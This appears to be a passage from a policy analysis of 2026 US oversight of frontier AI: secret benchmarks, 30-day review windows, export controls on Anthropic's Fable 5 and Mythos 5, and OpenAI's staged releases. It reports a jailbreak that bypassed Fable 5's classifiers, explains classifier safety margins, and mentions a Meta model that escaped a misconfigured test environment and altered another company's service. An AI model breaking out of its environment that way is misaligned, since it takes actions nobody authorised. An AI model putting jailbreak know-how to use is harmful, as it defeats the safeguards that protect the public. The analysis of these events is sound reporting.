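Keeping a test private is enough to stop developers from training their models on its questions, and CAISI already does this with PortBench. Classifying the test also lets testers use secret intelligence about hackers, or unpatched flaws, which could bring it much closer to a real attack than a collection of puzzles.

A Semafor columnist says the guidelines also give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a reasonable case for secrecy, though it adds to the NSA's own interest in strong hacking models.

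Developers are affected first, because they cannot run the test themselves to find out whether a planned model will cross the line. Older export-control rules avoided this problem. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that those rules published thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption keys, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Companies could work out their obligations without knowing how officials ran their tests. AI capability is harder to express as a single number than key length, but an approximate public threshold would still tell a developer whether to expect a review.

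Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outside expert can catch errors in the benchmark or in a designation. The June order partly remedies this by allowing officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer might therefore learn its own score but has no right to see it.

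### Who draws the line, and whether it moves

Section 3(a) of the Federal Register text leaves some doubt about what the NSA director decides. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA must build the benchmark and "determine the threshold" for a covered frontier model. The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Grammatically, that could mean the director chooses the threshold, but most readers take it to mean the director decides whether each model has crossed it. Liu thinks the director does both.

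The order does not specify whether the threshold is fixed. Its drafters told the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process, so they presumably expected changes. The reported framework uses the phrase "state of the art", which suggests a threshold that rises as the best models improve. According to Ramkumar, the phrase refers to cybersecurity and hacking ability as measured by performance benchmarks, which would fit the order. The national security risk that Axios described could be broader and include, for instance, help with biological weapons.

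A fixed threshold and a moving one can select quite different models. Let s be a model's benchmark score. Under a fixed rule, a model is covered if

s ≥ T

where T is a set score. Under a "state of the art" rule, it is covered if

s ≥ M − d

where M is the best score by any model so far, including the one being tested, and d is how far behind the leader a model can be and still count as state of the art. The table applies these rules to six imaginary models from developers A, B and C, with T = 50 and d = 10. **All the scores and thresholds are invented.**

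| Model | Month tested | Score | Best score so far | Fixed rule | State-of-the-art rule | Both rules together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 40 | 40 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| B1 | 3 | 55 | 55 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A2 | 5 | 70 | 70 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| C1 | 6 | 55 | 70 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| B2 | 9 | 85 | 85 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
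| C2 | 12 | 70 | 85 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The fixed rule excludes only A1. If capabilities keep rising, it will eventually cover almost every new model, including those of small companies, and a testing office with a limited staff could not keep up. The state-of-the-art rule keeps the workload down, but it selects A1, which might not be dangerous, and excludes C1, which has the same score as B1. If "national security risk" works like a fixed threshold, the August framework requires a model to meet both conditions, and only three of the six qualify.

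The case for treating C1 more lightly than B1 depends on A2's safeguards and who can use it, which a rule based only on scores would not account for. If A2 is widely available without strong safeguards, C1 gives attackers little that they could not already get. But if developer A allows only a few trusted organisations to use A2, or protects it with strong classifiers, C1 could be the most dangerous model that the public can use.

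The moving line also makes the status of a developer's model depend on rivals' unreleased models. Suppose A2 is still under government review when developer C finishes C1. The best public score is B1's 55, so C would reasonably think C1 was state of the art. Officials who know about A2 would disagree, and C could not have predicted that.

### The thirty days

Once the NSA director has designated a model, section 3(b)(ii) provides for government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Many reports describe this as a review before public release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, for example, refers to access before "any wider release". Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* keeps the order's wording. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the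 Chokepoint State* argues that reports of a 30-day wait before public release are either mistaken or use an odd definition of "public". The word "other" also suggests that the drafters saw the government as the first trusted partner.

The difference could delay public release by months. Suppose a developer gives officials access on 1 March and they use all 30 days. Selected partners could then start using the model on 31 March. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so if that took another 60 days, the public would get the model on 30 May, 90 days after the government did. Under the May draft's 90-day window, the public would have waited 150 days. Some industry officials had wanted a window of only 14 days, according to BGR.

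The text counts back from a partner release, so it does not fit a developer who wants to go straight to a public launch. The August framework may have dealt with this by counting from public release instead, since Axios and Nolan both describe a 30-day pre-release window, but they may have been using shorthand. It is impossible to tell without the document.

Thirty days is the maximum period of government access, so a developer could offer ten and still comply with the order. Officials do not have to report a result by day 30, and the order does not say what happens if they find a serious danger. Just Security notes that the government's access might end, or that the developer might agree to extend it. The developer and officials could also restrict a model to themselves and a few partners indefinitely.

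Anthropic had no plans for a general release of Mythos Preview, a decision it made before the order existed. The order would let a company and the government make a similar choice together, without setting a date to reconsider it.

### Conditions during the review

Under the reported storage rules, a high-security environment makes an unreleased model harder to steal, and logs help investigators find out who used it. The environment also has to keep the model from reaching outside systems. In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had gained internet access during a cyber test, after an outside testing company, Irregular, set up the environment incorrectly. The model then broke into another company's service and made unauthorised changes. The press accounts of the framework do not specify whether the government or the developer would host the secure environment, or who would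 be responsible if it failed.

The reported limit on employees could be the biggest change to how developers work. Axios did not specify whose employees it meant. Nolan inferred that a developer's own staff would lose some or all access to their model while officials examined it. The June order does not mention such a restriction. If so, the review could also slow fixes for any problems the testers find, since the engineers who know the model best would need to use it. The accounts do not explain how strict the limit is or whether it has exceptions for safety work.

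A review by several officials would not necessarily contradict the order, since the NSA director could designate the model while a wider group examined it. The group would add expertise, such as the Treasury's knowledge of risks to banks. But it is unclear whose view would prevail if its members disagreed, and that matters more to a developer waiting to launch than who conducted each test.

### Trusted partners

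Sharing a hacking-capable model with selected organisations first is meant to give defenders time to patch their systems before attackers have a tool of similar strength. Under section 3(b)(iii), developers could "collaborate with the Federal Government" to choose these partners. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order does not define a trusted partner or set criteria for choosing one. It also leaves open whether officials can add an organisation to the developer's list or remove one from it. OpenAI was similarly vague when it described its June preview of GPT-5.6. It said that the participation of its partners had been "shared with the government", which could mean either that it merely informed officials or that it needed their approval.

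Anthropic chose its partners for Mythos Preview on its own and later widened the group. Adding partners helps fix more flaws, but it also creates more accounts that a thief or a careless employee could misuse. Large technology companies can start using a new model quickly, but the rural hospitals and community banks that the June order is meant to help often cannot. They may therefore gain more from patched software than from access to the model.

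The missing criteria are a bigger problem because early access is also commercially valuable. Lawyers at A&O Shearman advised companies to contact the relevant agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners, according to Just Security, which saw this as a sign of a patronage relationship. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. These warnings concern what secret selection would allow and do not describe anything officials have done.

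It was also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment, and the UK did not respond. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. This matters most for the UK, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models. If the institute had to wait for trusted-partner status, it might lose some of the time it now has to test models before release.

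The order has no separate step for general release. It does not require officials to issue a certificate at the end, and it disclaims any licensing requirement, so under its terms the developer chooses the release date. In practice, OpenAI waited for the administration's approval before launching GPT-5.6 broadly.

### Why open-weight models are outside the procedure

At the 4 August meeting, officials told companies that open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption covers both American and Chinese models. The framework also explicitly denies any intention to restrict open models after release, Axios reported. The White House did not respond to CNN's request for comment for *Open vs. closed* (2026), so explanations come mostly from outsiders and from officials' statements elsewhere.

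One explanation is that a voluntary scheme would be useless against Chinese developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The administration had considered other tools for those models:

- conditions on American companies that host Chinese models, including liability for security breaches
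- the Entity List, a Commerce Department list that would effectively cut off American access without a licence
- restrictions based on supply-chain security
- an official advisory discouraging their use

This explains the Chinese half of the exemption well but not the American half, since Nvidia and OpenAI both make open-weight models and could have taken part.

For American models, industrial policy is a better explanation. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Tech Brew also suggested that the White House wanted more homegrown open models after Chinese ones drew attention. Nvidia staff took part in the framework meetings, and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. There is no evidence that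 Huang's visit decided the matter. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

Open models also have security benefits. Pierre Stock, a vice president at the French developer Mistral, told CNN that companies can use them to build cyber defences suited to their own systems. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers does not need to send details of its security weaknesses to an outside supplier.

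The main objection is that a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from the market in June, but no developer can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government safety reviews of both kinds of model. Anthropic sells closed models, so such a rule would also burden its cheaper competitors, but that does not make the point about recalling weights wrong.

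Others worry about competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* had reported in July that Microsoft was considering a DeepSeek model for its Copilot assistant. Some makers of open models told Nolan that the exemption could put them at a disadvantage, because customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". They were also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Both effects are plausible, because an exempt developer can launch sooner but has no government test to show a cautious buyer.

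In the short term, the exemption probably covered few models as capable as Mythos Preview. In CAISI's July tests, the Chinese open models were well behind the leading American ones at hacking. But The Economist estimated that China's leading models, most of them open-weight, were six to ten months behind their American equivalents. If the gap is the same for hacking, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview was in April 2026 should appear between October 2026 and February 2027.

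Officials were already considering a change when they announced the exemption. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that they told industry representatives at the August meeting they might extend the framework to open models. Eight days later, WIRED reported that the White House planned to include open models once they reached the same "frontier level" as the strongest closed ones, such as the Mythos class and GPT-5.6. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, relayed the report and noted that the White House had not yet published a revised text, a threshold or a list of models.

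The effect of that plan depends on whether the threshold moves. If "frontier level" means the abilities that Mythos and GPT-5.6 had in August 2026, open models will eventually reach it. If it means the level of the best closed model at the time, an open model that stays six months behind will never qualify, however dangerous it becomes.

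## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which customers were already using. It withdrew the controls 18 days later. Commerce acted under export law throughout. The classified benchmark that the June order called for did not yet exist, and officials completed the voluntary framework about seven weeks after Commerce imposed the controls.

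### The launch on 9 June

In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use. Fable 5's classifiers handed risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported that in early data at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a handover. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers might block some harmless requests at first. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

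Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had already spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

It is less clear whether officials approved the launch. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report republished by the Miami Herald, cites a person close to Anthropic who said they had. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company for the weaker claim that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and they had not objected. If officials did approve it, Commerce overrode another office's decision within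 three days.

Security officials were already losing trust in Anthropic over a separate dispute about which organisations had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relayed a Washington Post account of the dispute. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when officials asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

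### Amazon's report and the ninety minutes

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Accounts differ on how the White House found out. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it on 11 June during a call about something else, and that officials then referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers, were a concern.

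The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it was told in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time to take both models down within ninety minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in ninety minutes, so withdrawal was in practice the only way to meet the deadline.

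Some later accounts, including the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat the ninety minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the export controls. According to Axios' chronology, the deadline had passed almost three hours before the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had therefore refused a request that, as far as anyone has reported, had no legal order behind it. After receiving the order, it cut off access by about 10 p.m.

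A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but could not establish what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations, according to Nolan.

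### Why Anthropic shut off everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quoted the passage. The letter also covered "deemed exports", in which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

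Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power under a 2018 statute to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers dispute whether either covers a model that customers only use over the internet. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter, but Reuters reported that Lutnick feared diversion to foreign military intelligence, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both could be right if he named the type of risk but gave no evidence for it.

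The order formally allowed US citizens in the United States to keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic would also have had to block its own foreign staff from using the models. It therefore suspended both models for everyone and kept its other Claude models available. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew this would happen and used export law to get a complete shutdown. The ninety-minute demand supports that reading, because officials had already asked Anthropic to take the models down for everyone.

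Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but the talks had stalled by the next day. Both models were still offline on 18 June, although some accounts wrongly say they returned that day. On 23 June a customer, Legion, sued the government over the order, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. Legion makes litigation software and has employees in Canada.

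### What the bypass produced

Anthropic's description of the bypass became more serious during June. In its statement on the day of the order, the company said it had seen the technique find a small number of minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June after a review with the government and Amazon, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same.

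| What Amazon got from Fable 5 | Weaker models that matched it in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|
| A number of software flaws | Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Code showing how to exploit one of them | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model, so if Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese intelligence service did not need Fable 5 to get these particular results.

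Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. Its tests support that conclusion for the flaws in Amazon's report, which Anthropic called relatively simple. But every model passed, so the tests cannot show whether the technique would get more out of Fable 5 on a problem too hard for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also did not say how many attempts each model needed.

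Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". In her view, the researchers had obtained help that defenders need from every AI model. She also signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June, including people from Nvidia, Adobe and Google, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", as quoted by CyberScoop. Moussouris's opinion carries more weight than the number of signatures because she had read the report, although Anthropic chose her to review it.

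CAISI's July tests gave the letter only partial support, since Mythos Preview clearly beat GPT-5.5 on one of the two hacking tests.

Officials were more concerned about the model behind the safeguards than about what this bypass had produced. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that reasoning, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws hardly matters, because the next bypass of Fable 5 might reach abilities that GPT-5.5 lacks. Much of the case for this view came from Anthropic, which had called Mythos Preview too risky for general release. A cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

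### How a classifier's safety margin works

The dispute over whether the bypass was serious comes partly from how Anthropic set up Fable 5's classifiers. Many security requests are neither plainly harmless nor plainly dangerous, and no classifier sorts them perfectly. If a developer blocks only what is clearly dangerous, small errors let harmful requests through. Anthropic therefore also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

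To see the trade-off, imagine a classifier that gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything at or above a cutoff. A lower cutoff means a wider margin. The table shows what happens to 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Cutoff | Safety margin | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
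|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | None | 20 (20%) | 50 (0.5%) | 62% |
| 60 | Moderate | 8 (8%) | 300 (3%) | 23% |
| 40 | Wide | 2 (2%) | 1,200 (12%) | 8% |

Lowering the cutoff from 80 to 60 catches 12 more harmful requests and blocks 250 more harmless ones, or about 21 for each harmful request caught. Lowering it again to 40 catches only six more and blocks another 900, or 150 for each. As the cutoff falls, catching each additional harmful request means blocking more requests from ordinary users. Because harmless requests are so much more common, they make up most of what the classifier blocks even when the margin is only moderately wide.

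The margin also affects how serious a jailbreak is. Someone who gets only slightly past the classifier gets help with requests that the developer had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic put the Amazon finding in this category because it believed the model had helped only with routine defensive work. A jailbreak that got help with plainly dangerous requests would be much worse. A wide margin can therefore make a model safer while giving researchers more harmless jailbreaks to report. If officials treated every jailbreak as equally serious, they would penalise the most cautious developers.

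Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier to catch the behaviour it described. The company said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure covers one technique, and attackers can try more than once. If one attempt in 100 got through and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

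1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 63% for 100 attempts. In reality, repeated attempts are not independent, and they give a developer more chances to notice. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data so that it can investigate jailbreaks.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Later updates reduced this kind of overblocking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the biology classifier's rules and retraining it cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in the company's tests, while the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. With Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures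 and safeguards* (2026). The invented table shows a single classifier at different cutoffs, but a better-trained one can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones.

According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is not known to have published these tests, so the only source for this verdict is Anthropic, which benefits from it. If Anthropic reported it accurately, the verdict is awkward for the government, because its own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

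### Mythos 5 returns first

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected users, but the controls on Fable 5 remained. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the models' "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

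The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's overseas partners still had to wait.

Releasing the less protected model first suggests that officials cared more about who had access than about weak safeguards, since they can check a list of organisations but not the general public. The annex also gave Commerce control over the Mythos list, which had caused friction before Fable 5 came out. Nationality, the test on 12 June, no longer mattered for staff at the listed organisations.

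*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Lutnick addressed the letter to the company's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, who had met him during the talks. Amodei had taken a hands-off role, which people familiar with the talks said helped reduce friction.

### The settlement of 30 June

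Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed the terms from a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

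Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms remain undisclosed.

Anthropic published four commitments of its own the same day:

- **Early access:** Government partners will get expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Anthropic staff will help officials test both before a broad release.
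- **Information sharing:** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse quickly, notify officials and let them test the new safeguards. It will share its threat reports before publication and join the clearinghouse for software flaws.
- **Joint research:** Anthropic will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
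- **A common standard:** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for frontier developers.

It is unclear which of these promises Commerce could treat as binding. They are more detailed than the published terms of the letter, but almost all concern Anthropic's conduct. None requires Fable 5 to maintain a set level of jailbreak resistance, and Anthropic did not promise to keep blocking 99% of attempts to use the reported technique. In its early-access promise, Anthropic did not specify who decides whether a model "materially" advances the frontier.

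### What standard the government applied

Diversion risk is the nearest thing to an official standard. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes an announcement in which Lutnick referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, which implies that the risks had fallen since 12 June. By then Anthropic had a new classifier and had made its promises. The government's own defences may also have improved, since an official had said the model should stay locked down until the national security apparatus was "hardened". But Commerce has not explained how it measured diversion risk or how low the risk had to be.

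A capability threshold would explain why officials acted against these models and not GPT-5.5, but not why they lifted the controls, since Anthropic restored the same underlying model and had only strengthened the safeguards around it.

The strength of the safeguards explains Fable 5's return better, but not the earlier return of Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan cited press reports that officials had insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass. If that was the requirement, Fable 5 still did not meet it on 30 June, when Anthropic repeated that probably no model could fully resist jailbreaks.

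Cooperation fits the sequence of events best. Officials complained that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously, and the published terms of the settlement are mainly about working with the government. In Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick explained on 2 September why the administration now trusted the company: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Another developer could learn from this to withdraw a model when officials ask and argue afterwards, but it still would not know how strong its model's safeguards had to be.

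Some critics suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. According to Kahn, Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The quick settlement and the earlier concern over the Mythos access list suggest that officials had a real security motive, but do not rule out a political one.

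On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard, what criteria it would use to lift the controls, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could instead publish a general control once it had identified the technical features that worried it.

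## How different developers' releases were treated

On 26 June 2026, the day Commerce let Anthropic restore selected organisations' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-5.6, to a small group of customers. The administration had asked OpenAI not to release it more widely. The Anthropic and OpenAI models had similar hacking ability, so the two June cases are the best evidence on whether officials treated similar models the same way.

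### The request to OpenAI

ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Axios called the request the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

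A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* gave the further reason that a staggered release would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals or hostile governments had the model.

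OpenAI was in a better position than Anthropic had been. It had been working with officials on the launch since before the export controls of 12 June, and nobody outside the company yet depended on the model. The Information reported that Altman told staff a limited preview was the best way to get to a wide release as soon as possible.

Accounts differ on how free OpenAI was to refuse. It presented its compliance as voluntary, but Tom's Hardware relayed a source's claim that the US government had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. The Commerce Department had forced a rival's products off the market less than two weeks earlier, so even an unstated threat would have been credible.

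### Thirteen days of preview

The GPT-5.6 preview included all three models in the family: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Around 20 organisations got access, according to the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and officials gave feedback. TechSpot found it unclear what a customer had to show to qualify.

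In its launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

In the same post, OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. According to Roytburg and Nolan, the company also planned two more weeks of human red-teaming before the public launch. The preview lasted 13 days, so the government's request may have delayed OpenAI less than the headlines suggested, although the company said it would have preferred a different kind of launch.

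### A clearance that the White House denied giving

On 7 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release GPT 5.6 broadly. CAISI had done additional testing, and OpenAI had sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

A White House official rejected this description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Reuters could not immediately verify the approval (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026), but OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Smillie (*Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026). The official's statement is accurate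 about the June order, which disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI's account better describes what happened, since the company held back a finished product until officials were satisfied.

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not say whether these were new safeguards, limits on particular customers or something minor, so a developer preparing a similar model would have learned nothing about what to build. He approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly.

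OpenAI's own documents became less informative about the government's role over these months. The contents page of OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with a model) for GPT-5.5, released in April, lists a cyber evaluation by CAISI. The matching chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has cyber results from the testing company Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute but none from CAISI, although Axios' source said CAISI had tested the model. This may be because White House officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

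### GPT-6 Astra goes through the framework

Astra, OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5.6, was the first model that a developer is known to have submitted under the voluntary framework. It was also the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking ability, the higher of two levels in its internal Preparedness Framework. A Critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 "High", the level for models that remove bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale.

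OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of the expert-led tests behind the rating. Staff gave the model a browser's source code and a goal, but were not allowed to give hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. The staff then found that the test version lacked some of the official release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In similar tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had found pieces of such attacks but never a complete one.

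OpenAI slowed the release of Astra on its own initiative. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay on 7 August, the same week that officials briefed companies on the framework. Those companies still did not know how to approach the government, how long a review would take or who would see the model. OpenAI said that month that it would work with "relevant government agencies" on testing. Officials may have started testing before 7 August. If they started only after that date, they had at most 27 days before the first customers got Astra on 3 September, which would be within the order's 30-day limit.

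The day before the launch, Altman confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), saying it was voluntary, "But we of course did it." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had reported nothing that needed changing. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) called this a weaker statement than it sounds, because the framework gave officials no approval to withhold. On that view, OpenAI's own Critical rating, which requires stronger safeguards before release, constrained the launch more than the government did.

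OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The launch version would review code and help patch it but would not write demonstration attacks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI planned to release less restrictive versions for defenders in the following weeks.

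### The releases side by side

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
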